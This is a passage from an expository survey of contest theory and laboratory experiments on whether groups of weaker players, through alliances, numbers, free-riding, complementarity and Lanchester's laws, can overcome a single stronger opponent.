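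Free-riding raises these numbers. With linear costs and a public prize, the method of the previous section gives a break-even number of k^(γ/(1−γ)) for γ between 0 and 1. Against k = 100, that is 100 members at γ = 0.5 and 10,000 at γ = 2/3, compared with 10 and 22 under full pooling. Numbers can therefore offset strength even with linear costs if members' efforts complement one another, but at γ = 1 no number is enough. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel compare the effect of complementarity to that of rising marginal costs in Esteban and Ray's model. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2019) shows that moderate complementarity can also give rivals a reason to ally.

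The formula gives strange results near γ = 0. In Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's example, a group of 11 faces a group of 10. Their equation gives the larger group a 70 percent chance of winning at γ = 0.1 but only 26 percent at γ = −0.1. They attribute the drop to the factor n^(1/γ). At γ = 0.1, ten people supplying one unit each produce ten billion units together, and at γ = −0.1 they produce one ten-billionth of a unit. No real group works either way, so results for γ close to zero are a poor guide to actual alliances.

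This oddity arises because γ controls both how hard members are to replace and how much a larger group gets out of a given total effort. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel separate the two in their work on the group-size paradox, using a more general formula in which n members who each supply effort x produce n^δ·x^β, whatever the value of γ. The break-even number under full pooling is then k^(1/δ). A string quartet's players are very hard to replace, for example, but a fifth player would not necessarily improve it. Predicting whether numbers can offset strength therefore requires evidence of how output grows with membership, not just evidence that members depend on one another.

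Complementarity does not eliminate free-riding either. *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2013) finds that γ has no effect on anyone's effort when groups are equal in size and all their members have the same stake. When stakes differ within a group, it finds that greater complementarity (a lower γ) makes the members work more equally but makes the group less likely to win.

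For example, suppose one pair has stakes of $1.5 million and $500,000, and the rival pair has $1 million each. At γ = 1, the uneven pair relies entirely on the member with the larger stake and wins 60 percent of the time. At γ = 0.5, both members matter and each pair wins half the time. At γ = −1, the member with the smaller stake holds the uneven pair back, and the pair wins only 45 percent of the time. An alliance of specialists therefore needs every member to care about winning, but one committed donor can be enough when an alliance pools money.

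### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how the strength of a fighting force might depend on its numbers. He derived the linear law for one way of fighting and the square law for another.

Suppose a strong fighter needs one minute to defeat a weak one, and a weak fighter inflicts 1 percent of the damage needed to defeat the strong one each minute. If the weak fighters come through a narrow gate one at a time, each inflicts 1 percent before falling, so it takes 100 of them to win. This is the linear law, which corresponds to k = 100 and γ = 1.

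If n of them all attack at once, they inflict n percent damage in the first minute, n − 1 percent in the second, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 percent. Fourteen are enough to defeat the strong fighter, since their total is 105 percent. Each additional fighter adds damage and also keeps the others alive longer, because the strong fighter has one more opponent to deal with.

Lanchester's version of this second case uses large forces whose firepower shrinks as they take losses. Let W be the number of weak fighters still standing and S the remaining strength of the other side. Each unit of S eliminates s weak fighters per minute, and each weak fighter destroys w units of S:

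dW/dt = −sS and dS/dt = −wW.

Dividing one equation by the other gives wW·dW = sS·dS, and integrating gives

wW² − sS² = constant.

If the constant is positive, the weak side still has fighters when the strong side has none. A force's strength is therefore its fighters' quality multiplied by the square of their number. For a single strong player, S starts at 1 and k is s/w, so the two sides are evenly matched when W² = k. Ten weak fighters therefore match a strong player with k = 100. The example required fourteen because its strong player fought at full power to the end, while this one weakens as the damage mounts.

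Lanchester's square law corresponds to γ = 0.5 in the CES formula, which then gives n fighters a strength of n^(1/γ) = n². This correspondence covers only the effect of numbers. In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, as in a contest with a very large r, whereas a lower r adds chance.

The linear law also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area. More fighters on one side then give the other more targets to hit, so each side's losses depend on both numbers:

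dW/dt = −sSW and dS/dt = −wWS.

The ratio of the two rates of loss is now fixed at s/w, so wW − sS is constant and the break-even number is again k.

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel quote Clausewitz's remark that nobody would find a modern battle in which an army beat one twice its size. Under the linear law, the smaller army could win if its soldiers were more than twice as effective as the larger army's. Under the square law, they would have to be more than four times as effective. How well either law fits actual battles and animal fights has to be tested with data.

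The square law holds only if all the weak fighters can reach their opponent at the same time. Against an opponent with k = 100, ten who arrive together have a strength of 100. If they arrive as two groups of five, they have a strength of only 25 + 25 = 50, so the strong player defeats one group and then the other. The strong player can therefore weaken an alliance by choosing a narrow battlefield or by striking before its members assemble.

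### One breach against defence everywhere

When the strong player can win by breaking through at any one point, the group has to defend every point, as a householder has to lock every window against a burglar. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta mention that Clark and Konrad (2007) modelled terrorist attacks this way, with the attackers' best effort deciding the outcome.

The chance that every member holds falls quickly as a group grows. If each of 100 members holds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, about 37 percent. With 1,000 members, it is less than one in 20,000. For a 90 percent chance that all 100 members hold, each would have to hold with probability of about 0.999.

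A strong player can also spread an attack over many members. Suppose each member spends one unit of effort on his or her own defence, the strong player divides one unit evenly among the attacks, and r is 1 in each. A member then holds with probability n/(n + k), and all n hold with probability

(n/(n + k))^n.

If k = 5, a lone member holds 17 percent of the time. The chance that every member holds falls to 2 percent in a group of ten and to less than 1 percent in a group of a hundred, because each new member adds a point to attack. A group of a hundred would have even odds only if k were about 0.7, meaning the attacker was less able than any member. If the members could instead see a single attack coming and all rush to the same point, their efforts would add up, and k members would be enough for even odds.

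Defenders' expectations about their colleagues make their position worse. *Best shot versus weakest link in political lobbying* analyses an all-pay auction over a public prize in which one group's largest individual effort counts against the smallest individual effort in the other group, the defenders. In one type of equilibrium, each member of the best-shot group sometimes makes the largest effort anyone would make, while each defender sometimes makes the smallest. A defender who expects a colleague to make almost no effort has little reason to make any more. In the other type, members of the best-shot group sometimes make the largest effort and sometimes the smallest, while the defenders spread their efforts over the whole range without favouring any one level.

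The group gains the advantage when one success by any member is enough. If each of 100 members has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw in the strong player's plan, and their chances are independent, the group finds one 63 percent of the time. With 500 members, the chance exceeds 99 percent. Whether numbers help in such contests therefore depends on which side needs only one success.

A group that can survive a few failures also does much better. If 100 members each hold with probability 0.99, being able to absorb one breach raises the group's chance of surviving from 37 to 74 percent, and being able to absorb two raises it to 92 percent. This spare capacity can help a large alliance more than adding members or slightly improving defences at every point.

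These figures assume that members succeed or fail independently, which is not true of members who use the same software, suppliers or methods. In the extreme case, either all of them fail together or none do. A group that must hold everywhere then holds 99 percent of the time instead of 37, because it effectively has one point to defend. But the chance of success for a group that needs only one success drops from 63 percent to 1 percent, because all its attempts amount to one.

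## Theory: when weaker players ally against the strongest

The models of free-riding and complementarity assume the group already exists. Weak players who each want the prize for themselves must first decide whether to ally, and each will join only if that is better for them than fighting alone.

### Allies with a fixed amount of strength

In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) studies three players who each have a fixed stock of strength, such as arms, and so cannot free-ride. Two of them may fight the third together and, if they win, compete with each other for the prize. Skaperdas shows that an alliance forms if and only if the contest success function (CSF) has increasing returns, meaning that two players' strength counts for more when combined than when used separately. In the ratio form, this requires r above 1.

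Suppose two weak players have a strength of 1 each and the strong player has 2. If the weak players ally, they win half the time and each ends up with the prize in half of those cases. A weak player's chances of getting the prize are:

| Decisiveness | Alone | Allied with the other weak player | Allied with the strong player |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 29% | 25% | 26% |
| r = 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
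| r = 2 | 17% | 25% | 18% |
| r = 4 | 6% | 25% | 6% |

At r = 2, the strong player would also like an ally, which would raise its chance from 67 to 72 percent. But each weak player does better allying with the other weak one, because if it helps the strong player win, it must then face the strong player alone. In a survey of the theory, *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, Bloch (2010) reports that the two weakest players always ally under the ratio form.

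Under Hirshleifer's difference form, two weak players may not ally against a strong one. If each extra unit of strength triples a side's relative odds, a weak player gets the prize 20 percent of the time alone, 25 percent when allied with the other weak player and 22.5 percent when allied with the strong one. If each unit multiplies the odds by only 2.2, the figures are 24, 25 and 26 percent, so a weak player does best by siding with the strong one.

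An alliance of the weaker players can also help one of them much more than the other. In an example that Bloch takes from Tan and Wang (1997), three players have strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and r is 2. If they all fight separately, their chances of winning are 55, 38 and 6 percent. If the two weaker players ally, the chances become 42, 50 and 8 percent, which makes the second-strongest player the most likely to win. With four players, Tan and Wang find that two pairs form unless the strongest player has more strength than the two weakest combined. In that case, the three weakest unite against the strongest, and if they win, the two weakest then unite against their remaining ally.

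### The alliance formation puzzle

Allying becomes much less attractive once players choose how hard to fight. Boudreau and Sanders, in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, give a simple case with three equal players, linear costs and r = 1. If the prize is $900,000 in cash and all three fight separately, each spends $200,000, wins a third of the time and gains $100,000 on average after costs.

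If two of them ally and agree to split the money evenly, each is competing for only $450,000 and would rather the other paid. Together they spend $100,000, down from $400,000, and their combined chance of winning falls from two thirds to one third. Their net gain still averages $100,000 each, so even a small cost of setting up the alliance would leave them worse off. The outsider's net gain rises from $100,000 to $400,000. Real players often ally anyway, which economists call the alliance formation puzzle.

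The result changes if the outsider is stronger. With a capability ratio of k, two weak players who fight separately have a combined chance of winning of 2/(2k + 1). Allying and splitting a win evenly halves that chance to 1/(2k + 1) but multiplies each one's net gain by (1 + k)/2. For example, with k = 5 and a prize of $1 million, their combined chance falls from 18 to 9 percent, while each one's net gain rises from about $8,300 to $24,800. Before allying, they spent heavily to compete with each other as well as with the strong player. As allies, they spend a quarter as much. Two weak players may therefore choose an alliance that makes the strong player more likely to win.

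The allies may also have to fight each other over the spoils. An ally who expects to spend effort on that fight has less reason to work for the victory. Konrad (2011), in *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, calls this a hold-up problem and distinguishes it from the free-rider problem.

*Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2002) includes both problems in a model with quadratic costs. One of its examples of allies who later fell out is the United States and the Soviet Union after the defeat of Nazi Germany. With three equal players and a prize worth $1 million, each player's expected net gain is $222,000 if they all fight separately. If two ally, their combined chance of winning drops from 67 to 46 percent. Each ally's expected gain falls to $151,000, while the outsider's rises to about $412,000. If the allies could split the prize evenly without a fight, each would gain about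 $219,000, so nearly all of their loss comes from the expected fight over the prize.

Allies do no better against a strong opponent. If the outsider has k = 2, allying reduces the pair's chance from 46 to 30 percent and each ally's gain from about $141,000 to $94,000. Esteban and Sákovics find numerically that no two of the three players would both want to ally, whatever the players' relative strengths. They also consider allies with similar aims, each of whom gets some benefit if the other wins. Two equal players still lose by allying, but the loss shrinks as their interests converge and disappears when they agree completely.

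When the allies agree completely, the prize is a public good for them, so they have no spoils to fight over. But in this model a formal alliance does not benefit them, because they were already on the same side and still choose their efforts separately. To do better, they would have to coordinate those efforts.

### Circumstances in which allying pays

Each proposed solution to the puzzle changes one of the assumptions behind it. The assumption about free-riding looks too pessimistic, since *Brothers in Arms* (2010) found much less free-riding among allies in experiments than the theory predicts.

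Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, limit what each player can spend. In the version Bloch describes, the highest bid always wins. Suppose the prize is $1 million, the strong player can spend up to $400,000 and two weak players can spend up to $250,000 each. If the weak players fight separately, the strong player can bid just over $250,000 and be sure of winning. If they pool their money, they can outbid the strong player at a joint cost of $400,000. They then fight each other for the prize, and each spends another $250,000. Each has an even chance of winning and gains $50,000 on average after all costs.

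The limits have to be intermediate. If the weak players had less than $200,000 each, they could not outbid the strong player together. If they had more than $300,000 each, their final fight would use up so much of the prize that the first victory would not be worth what they bid for it. The same calculation works for larger groups. Ten players with $50,000 each can beat an opponent who has $400,000, although they share a total gain of only $100,000. The model assumes that allies can agree on a joint bid. Without such an agreement, members could free-ride on the bid. Bloch notes that such models also give players the same resources again for the second fight.

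Complementary efforts can also offset the losses from fighting within an alliance. In Konishi and Pan's model, which uses the CES formula and linear costs, equally able players may join any alliance and must fight their allies for the prize if their side wins. When efforts are close substitutes, members leave to fight alone. When efforts are very complementary, everyone joins a single alliance, which is equivalent to having none. Only moderate complementarity supports two rival alliances of similar size, and everyone is then better off than without alliances. *Sequential Formation of Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2019) lets alliances refuse members. Strong complementarity then produces two unequal alliances. The larger forms first, and its members do better than those of the smaller one.

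These players are all equal, but the same equations can include a strong one. Two weak players who will fight over the spoils gain from allying against an opponent with k = 1 only if γ is below about 0.3. The limit rises to about 0.4 for k = 2 and about 0.7 for k = 5. As before, these gains include money saved. The alliance raises their combined chance of beating an opponent with k = 5 only if γ is below about 0.3, which means that two members who each supply one unit of effort must produce about nine units together.

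In *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel 2004), alliances are worthwhile because their members free-ride. When everyone belongs to an alliance and free-rides, everyone wastes less on fighting. With twelve equal players and a prize of $1 million, each gains about $6,900 after costs when they all fight separately. Each gains about $12,700 in two alliances of six and about $24,300 in six pairs, even though members of the winning alliance then fight each other over the prize. Garfinkel finds that stable alliances exist when there are enough players. This gives equally strong rivals a reason to form several alliances, but a strong player acting alone does not free-ride.

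Boudreau and Sanders propose fair division, in which allies share the prize in proportion to what each contributed, because of a treaty or a common sense of fairness. This removes free-riding, but on its own it only leaves the allies as well off as they would have been without an alliance, since each again competes for whatever his or her own effort can win. They gain only if allying also lowers their costs. If it lowers the cost of effort by 29 percent, for instance, each of two allies facing an equal opponent can expect a net payoff of about 17 percent of the prize, up from 11 percent. The paper reports larger gains, but they do not follow from its equations for effort and odds.

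Boudreau and Sanders cite studies of NATO in support of fair division. From 1960 to 1966, when NATO relied mainly on nuclear deterrence, richer members spent a larger share of their income on defence. That pattern disappeared after 1967, when NATO began to rely more on conventional forces and each member's safety depended more on its own contribution. The pattern returned in the 2000s. But members' contributions also became more complementary after 1967, so we cannot tell from its disappearance how much fairness mattered.

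Rivalry between allies can even strengthen them if their effort in the common fight also helps them afterwards. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, model countries that fight over the resources they have not turned into arms. The winning allies divide the loser's resources in proportion to their arms. Suppose two countries each hold a quarter of all resources and a third country holds half. If the two ally, their combined chance of winning falls from two thirds to one half, but each one's expected payoff rises from 11.1 to 12.5 percent of all resources because less goes into arms. The third country gains more, with its expected payoff rising from 11.1 to 25 percent.

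When Niou and Zeigler add the risk that the allies will turn on each other, the allies arm more heavily from the start, free-ride less and win more often. In Esteban and Sákovics's model, the prospect of a fight over the spoils has the opposite effect, because the allies' effort in the first fight doesn't help them in the second. Whether rivalry weakens an alliance therefore depends partly on whether members can reuse what they build for the common fight.

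### Promises to help

A player may also form an alliance to deter an attack. Bloch describes models with a challenger, a target and a potential ally of the target. In Morrow's (1994) model, the ally already knows how much a war would harm it. A treaty imposes burdens, such as joint manoeuvres or lost independence, that only an ally willing to fight would accept, so signing one signals that willingness to the challenger.

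In the models of Smith (1995, 1998), the ally learns the cost of war only later, and a treaty commits the ally because breaking it is costly. Suppose saving the target is worth $1 million to the ally, and the ally's help would reduce the challenger's chance of victory from 80 to 40 percent. Helping is then worth $400,000. If the cost of war is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, the ally helps 40 percent of the time. If breaking a treaty would cost the ally $300,000 in lost reputation, it helps 70 percent of the time. Fearon (1997) compared commitments with costly signals and found that countries do better on average by committing themselves.

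These models explain why allies make treaties, but they assume that two allies together are more likely to win than the target alone. In the alliance formation puzzle, free-riding prevents the allies from having this advantage.

Players may also misrepresent their strength when they choose partners. Konrad and Morath (2018) find that strong players prefer to stand alone when nobody knows how strong a potential ally is. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) saw similar self-selection in an experiment, where it was the weakly motivated players who had reason to seek allies. Refusing an alliance can therefore make a player look strong, so a weak player may refuse one to discourage competitors (Konrad and Morath, 2018). A strong player may join an alliance to make rivals overconfident or to free-ride. An alliance against a common opponent is thus likely to attract the members who plan to contribute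 least.

### What a defector expects the others to do

Whether an alliance lasts depends on what members think would happen if one of them left. Bloch compares the assumption that the alliance would collapse and everyone would fight alone with the assumption that the remaining members would stay allied.

Suppose ten equal players with linear costs have agreed to share $1 million peacefully, so each receives $100,000. If one player's departure would set all ten fighting one another, that player would gain only $10,000 after costs and so has no reason to leave. If the other nine would stay together, each of them would fight for only a ninth of the prize, so the defector would win 90 percent of the time and gain $810,000 after costs.

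The same problem arises when ten weak players face a strong one with k = 5 at r = 1. If they share a cash prize of $1 million equally and free-ride, each gains about $1,770 after costs. A member who left would gain about $380 if the alliance then collapsed. If the other nine stayed together, the defector would gain about $27,800, because their shares would be too small to be worth fighting for and only the defector and the strong player would compete. An alliance is therefore safer if its members can convince one another that a single departure would end it.

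An alliance's stability also varies irregularly with its size. In one of Bloch's examples, ten players have linear costs, and the prize loses about 9 percent of its value to each member when an alliance doubles in size. If any departure would make the alliance collapse, alliances of two and of six to nine players are stable, but alliances of three to five are not. An alliance that recruits one member at a time could therefore collapse before it reaches six members.

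### The balance of power

Niou and Ordeshook (1986) asked which countries would survive if any coalition with more than half of all resources could seize the rest. As Bloch explains, they call a country essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, meaning a coalition that would lose its majority if any member left. They proved that every country can counter a threat to eliminate it if and only if all countries are essential.

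Suppose four countries hold 40, 30, 25 and 5 percent of all resources. Any two of the three largest have a majority, so each of the three is essential, meaning it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one. If the countries with 40 and 30 percent threaten the one with 25, it can offer one of them a better deal to attack the other. The country with 5 percent is not essential, so it has nothing to offer and may disappear.

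When n equal weak countries face one that is k times as strong as each of them, the rule gives a break-even number of k. This matches the full-pooling benchmark because members again contribute everything they have. If n is greater than k, the strong country has less than half of all resources, every country is essential and all can survive. If n is less than k, the strong country needs no help and the weak ones are not essential.

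A country can survive and still lose resources. Niou and Ordeshook found that a distribution of resources is stable only if one country holds exactly half. Otherwise, some coalition can gain by taking from the rest, so weak countries may have to keep changing partners to survive.

### How the strong player can divide an alliance

Bargaining can protect a weak country, but the strong country can also use it to offer a member of the alliance a separate deal. Whether the strong country can offer enough depends on r and on the kind of prize.

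Suppose ten weak players pool everything against a strong player with k = 10 for $1 million in cash, which they would split equally. The group has an even chance of winning, so each member expects $50,000 before costs. If one member leaves, the group's chance at r = 1 falls from 50 to 47.4 percent, which is worth $26,300 to the strong player. That is less than the member would give up, so no bribe would suit both unless the member's effort cost more than about $24,000. At r = 4, the same departure lowers the group's chance to 39.6 percent and is worth $104,000 to the strong player, who can therefore afford to pay the member more than $50,000. Weak players with fixed strength have the most reason to ally in decisive contests, but those are also the contests in which the strong player gains most from buying one of them off.

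A public prize makes members cheaper to bribe. Suppose the prize is worth $1 million to each player and r = 1. A member who leaves lowers the group's chance of winning, but this reduces his or her own expected benefit by only $26,300, and the member saves the cost of effort. A strong player with the same stake gains $26,300 from the departure, so it can afford to pay the member to leave whenever effort has any cost. The other nine members lose about $237,000 between them, so together they could outbid the strong player, but each would prefer the others to pay.

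The strong player may not need to pay in advance. Suppose ten weak players compete for $1 million in cash against a strong player with k = 5, and the stronger side always wins. The strong player promises $20,000 after victory to anyone who has left the alliance. If everyone stays, the alliance wins and each member receives $100,000, so nobody gains by leaving. But if each expects the other nine to leave, staying is hopeless and each takes the $20,000. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, the strong player wins a contest it would otherwise have lost and pays out a fifth of the prize. The alliance would be much harder to divide if its members could see one another's choices or sign a binding agreement.

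The strong player has less reason to keep such promises after winning, and a member who takes the deal loses the allies who might have enforced it. Niou and Zeigler conclude that joining a stronger side is generally better when its members are friends, and opposing it is generally better when they are enemies. A strong player whom nobody trusts may therefore struggle to attract allies, however much it offers.

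### Allies who share only an enemy

Two players can avoid the quarrel over spoils if they want different things. In a model by Kovenock and Roberson (2007), which Bloch summarises, one player fights two opponents on separate battlefields, and the opponents may transfer resources to each other before the fighting starts. For some distributions of resources, both opponents gain from a transfer. *The Robustness of ‘Enemy-of-My-Enemy-is-My-Friend’ Alliances* finds that such transfers can also benefit both allies when each contest is a lottery.

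For example, suppose a strong player has 100 units of strength to divide between two opponents, one with 90 units and one with 10. The two prizes are worth the same, and r is 1 in each contest. The strong player does best by sending 60 units against the larger opponent and 40 against the smaller. The larger opponent then wins its contest 60 percent of the time, and the smaller one wins 20 percent of the time.

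If the larger opponent gives 5 units to the smaller, the strong player has to move about 4 units to the smaller opponent's front. The smaller opponent's chance rises to 25 percent, and the larger one's rises slightly, to 60.4 percent, even though it has given resources away. In this example, the donor gains only if it starts with at least 5.8 times as much as the recipient. Neither ally has to trust the other to fight or share anything, because the transfer happens beforehand and each keeps whatever it wins. But the arrangement works only if the strong player has to take strength from one front to reinforce the other. If the strong player has enough for both, the transfer only weakens the donor.

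## Laboratory experiments on groups and alliances

Economic theory predicts that a group of weak players is unlikely to beat one strong player when the prize is public and effort has a linear cost, because the whole group then spends no more than one member would spend alone. Experimenters can recreate these conditions in a laboratory, where effort is usually money, so every unit costs the same, and the rules state who receives the prize. In most of these experiments, groups spend much more than the theory predicts, and larger groups usually beat smaller ones.

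### Larger groups against smaller ones

According to Sheremeta, the psychologists Rapoport and Bornstein ran the first experiment on group size in contests in 1989. A group of three competed against a group of five. Each member could contribute everything or nothing, and the group with more contributors won. Members of the larger group contributed less, as Olson would have expected, but their group still won more often.

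A larger group can win more often even if each of its members is less likely to contribute. Suppose each member of the smaller group contributes 60 percent of the time and each member of the larger group 50 percent. The larger group then has more contributors in 55 percent of contests, the smaller group has more in 20 percent, and the rest are ties. Levine and Palfrey (2007) found the same pattern in a voting experiment, where people in larger groups made less effort but the larger groups won more often.

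Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy (2010), in *Public Good Provision in Inter-team Conflicts*, also set three people against five but let them contribute any amount. The subjects were 96 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, who played 80 rounds and joined a new team in each. Every round, each person received 40 points and decided how many to contribute to the team. A team's chance of winning the 150-point prize equaled its share of the two teams' total contributions, so r was 1.

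In half of the sessions, the winners split the prize equally. An equal share was worth 50 points in the smaller team and 30 in the larger one, so theory predicts that the larger team will contribute less in total and usually lose. In the other half, the winners divided the prize in proportion to their contributions, and theory predicts that everyone will contribute the same amount.

| Sharing rule | Three-person team, per head | Five-person team, per head | Five-person team's chance of winning |
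|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, predicted | 7.8 | 2.8 | 37.5% |
| Equal, observed | 16.8 | 17.4 | 63.4% |
| Proportional, predicted | 32.8 | 32.8 | 62.5% |
| Proportional, observed | 25.0 | 31.2 | 67.5% |

The chances in the last column are calculated from the average contributions. Under equal sharing, members of the larger team gave six times as much as predicted, and their team became the more likely winner. Proportional sharing raised contributions further, as theory predicts. Sheremeta cites two other experiments with the same result.

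Kugler and colleagues did not isolate free-riding, however. Each point contributed also returned half a point to every member of the team, whoever won the prize. This added up to 2.5 points for the larger team and 1.5 for the smaller one, so a public-spirited person had more reason to contribute in the larger team. The larger team also had more points to spend, and Kugler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of its size from that of its wealth.

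They also report that everyone earned much less than predicted, but they calculated the predictions as if each winner received the whole prize instead of a share. With equal sharing, the theory predicts about 75 points for each member of the smaller team and 55 for each member of the larger. The subjects earned 70 and 77 respectively, so members of the larger team did better than predicted.

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, compared individuals and groups in contests at the University of Nottingham. The contests matched two individuals, an individual and a group of four, or two groups of four. Opponents stayed the same for twenty rounds. Each person received 1,000 points a round and could spend any of them on the contest, which worked like a lottery. Every member of the winning side received the full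 prize of 1,000 points. Theory predicts that each side will spend 250 points in total, whether it has one member or four.

Groups spent more than four times the predicted amount on average, and about twice as much as individuals did. Individuals spent about the same against a group as against another individual. A group of four therefore had about a two-in-three chance of beating one person, compared with the even chance predicted in theory. If each member had spent as much as the lone player, the group would have had an 80 percent chance.

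Each member of a group spent about half as much as someone who fought alone. If a lone player with a capability ratio of k = 2 had spent the same amount as the lone players in the experiment, four people would have been just enough to give the group even odds. In theory, no number would be enough with linear costs and a public prize. The four students did as well as theory would predict for a group with quadratic costs.

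*Rent seeking in groups* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2011) also matched individuals with groups of four and found overspending in every combination of individuals and groups. According to Sheremeta, larger groups spent more in total in both studies. He concludes that larger groups were more likely to win in every existing experiment on group size, even when theory predicted otherwise. The 2018 version of his review still lists the group-size paradox as the main prediction that experiments contradict.

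### Why people spend so much

Groups in contest experiments spend up to five times the Nash equilibrium amount, according to Sheremeta. Spending in the Nottingham experiment fell as subjects gained experience, but near the end two competing groups were still losing about 2.6 times the predicted amount. Kugler and colleagues saw no such decline when three people faced five. When three teams of three competed, contributions fell so slowly that reaching the predicted level would have taken several hundred rounds.

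Competition also raises groups' effort in physical work. Erev and colleagues (1993) paid people to pick oranges, either for their own output, for an equal share of their team's output, or for an equal share plus a bonus if their team outperformed another. Pickers produced 35 percent more when their team was competing, and their output tended to rise over time, while it tended to fall under the other two schemes.

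One explanation for overspending is that people are too competitive. Individuals overspend even when they compete without teammates, by a median of 72 percent in 30 experiments that Sheremeta compared. They may enjoy winning for its own sake, make mistakes, or care about earning more than their opponent.

Enjoyment of winning can't by itself explain why groups outspend individuals. If each group member enjoys winning as much as a lone player does, the prize is worth more to both, and in theory the two sides should still spend the same total. Sheremeta also doubts that competitiveness is the whole explanation, because overspending is much greater in contests between groups than in contests between individuals.

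A second explanation is that people are more cooperative than economists assume. In experiments where people can give to a common fund, they often give more than a selfish person would, and members of a competing group may be as generous to their team-mates. In the linear model, a group of four outspends an equally able individual by two to one if each member values a team-mate's winnings about a third as much as their own. Modest goodwill is therefore enough to produce the difference that Abbink and colleagues observed.

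The last explanation is parochial altruism, psychologists' term for goodwill towards one's own group combined with hostility towards outsiders. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) claim to have identified it as the motive behind group conflict and to have ruled out the alternatives. Sheremeta is less certain. He reports that most studies find generosity within groups but that hostility to outsiders is less common, and he cites a review by Yamagishi and Mifune that calls the evidence for parochial altruism mixed. *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta, 2025) continues the debate, starting from the observation that people in group conflicts have diverse preferences.

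These explanations affect a group's odds against a strong player differently. If everyone loves winning, the strong player overspends too, and the odds stay roughly the same. Goodwill among team-mates, however, helps only the group. An experiment by Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), which Sheremeta cites, found that the wish to protect one's own group is a significant motive for attacking another, so a group that feels threatened might fight especially hard.

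### Sum, best effort and worst effort

In most of these experiments, a group's effort is the sum of its members' contributions. Sheremeta (2011) compared this arrangement with contests in which only the highest or only the lowest effort in a group counted. Each group had three members, one of whom valued the prize more than the other two, and r was 1.

Groups made the greatest total effort when a group's effort was the sum of its members' efforts. The member with the highest stake contributed the most, but the others contributed too, although theory predicts that with linear costs they would leave all the work to that member. The member with the highest stake sometimes earned less than team-mates who free-rode.

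When only the best effort in a group counted, the keenest member made most of the effort and the others largely free-rode. The keenest member seems rarely to have relied on a less keen one. The groups therefore mostly avoided both duplicating effort and relying on someone with little at stake.

When only the lowest effort in a group counted, free-riding almost disappeared, and members with different stakes made similar efforts. The groups learned to coordinate on a common positive level of effort, although theory also allows an outcome in which nobody makes any. Later experiments by Cason and colleagues and by Brookins and colleagues confirmed this and found that most groups cooperated very closely if their members could talk.

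Three people can coordinate much more easily than a hundred, so the near absence of free-riding in these small groups doesn't mean that a large alliance could defend every point at once.

### Punishment, communication and leaders

In some of the contests between groups of four, Abbink and colleagues let members see what each team-mate had contributed and then pay to punish anyone they chose. Each point spent on punishment took three points from the target. Theory predicts that the option will make no difference, because someone who cares only about money would never pay to punish.

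The option to punish more than doubled spending on the contest in the final rounds. Direct spending equaled more than three quarters of the prize, and members' contributions became much more equal. With the cost of punishment included, the two groups together lost about 4,300 points a round competing for a prize worth 4,000 points to the winning group.

Punishment was wasteful in these contests because both groups could use it and their extra spending cancelled out. A lone player has no team-mates to punish, so only the group's effort would rise. Abbink and colleagues did not test a group with punishment against a lone player, but their figures suggest how large the effect might be. With punishment, each group spent more than 1,500 points a round near the end. Against a lone player who spent 500, that would give the group at least a 75 percent chance of winning if k were 1, and at least even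 odds if k were 3. Sheremeta cites a study by Sääksvuori and colleagues (2011) in which groups that could punish their members outperformed groups that could not.

The Nottingham subjects saw exactly what each team-mate contributed in every round, but members of a real alliance may be able to hide how little they do and so escape punishment.

Communication within a group also increases cooperation. Sheremeta says it makes a group behave more like one player. In a study he cites by Kugler and Bornstein (2013), an individual who took the part of a whole group was usually more likely to win than the competing group, presumably because one person does not have to coordinate with anyone. An alliance that communicates well can reduce the individual's advantage.

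When members of both groups communicate among themselves, the groups fight harder and earn less. Cason and colleagues found that groups consistently chose to communicate anyway. Communication between the two groups tends to have the opposite effect and can even end the conflict.

Leaders can coordinate a group too. In an experiment by Eisenkopf (2014), some leaders earned more when their group made more effort, some earned more when it made less, and others received a fixed payment. Groups made the most effort under leaders who profited from it and the least under those who profited from restraint. Members followed the leader's recommendation most closely when the leader's pay was fixed. An alliance may therefore get more effort from its members if its coordinator has no personal stake in how hard they work. But a strong player might weaken the alliance by secretly rewarding the coordinator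 for restraint.

### Allies who must divide the prize

The experiments on group size assign people to existing groups and fix in advance how the winners will share the prize. Ke, Konrad and Morath instead matched two allies against a single opponent and varied what happened if the allies won. Some allies knew they would split the prize peacefully, and others knew they would have to fight each other for it.

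*Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), a Max Planck Society summary, reports that two allies who would split the prize peacefully if they won together made only half as much effort as the lone player. In a lottery contest, this would give the allies a one-in-three chance of winning. Theory predicts the same effort ratio when costs are linear.

This result is an exception to Sheremeta's conclusion that larger groups are more likely to win, although he discusses the study under overspending and alliances, not group size. In another experiment by Ke, two people also faced one, but the pair spent more than the individual, so the evidence on groups of two is mixed. The prize may explain part of the difference between the allies in *Brothers in Arms* and the groups of four at Nottingham, where every winner received the full prize rather than a share.

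The allies' poor odds are compatible with the limited free-riding reported in the 2010 version of *Brothers in Arms* if the allies and their opponent all spent more than predicted by a similar proportion, because the allies' extra spending would then not have improved their odds.

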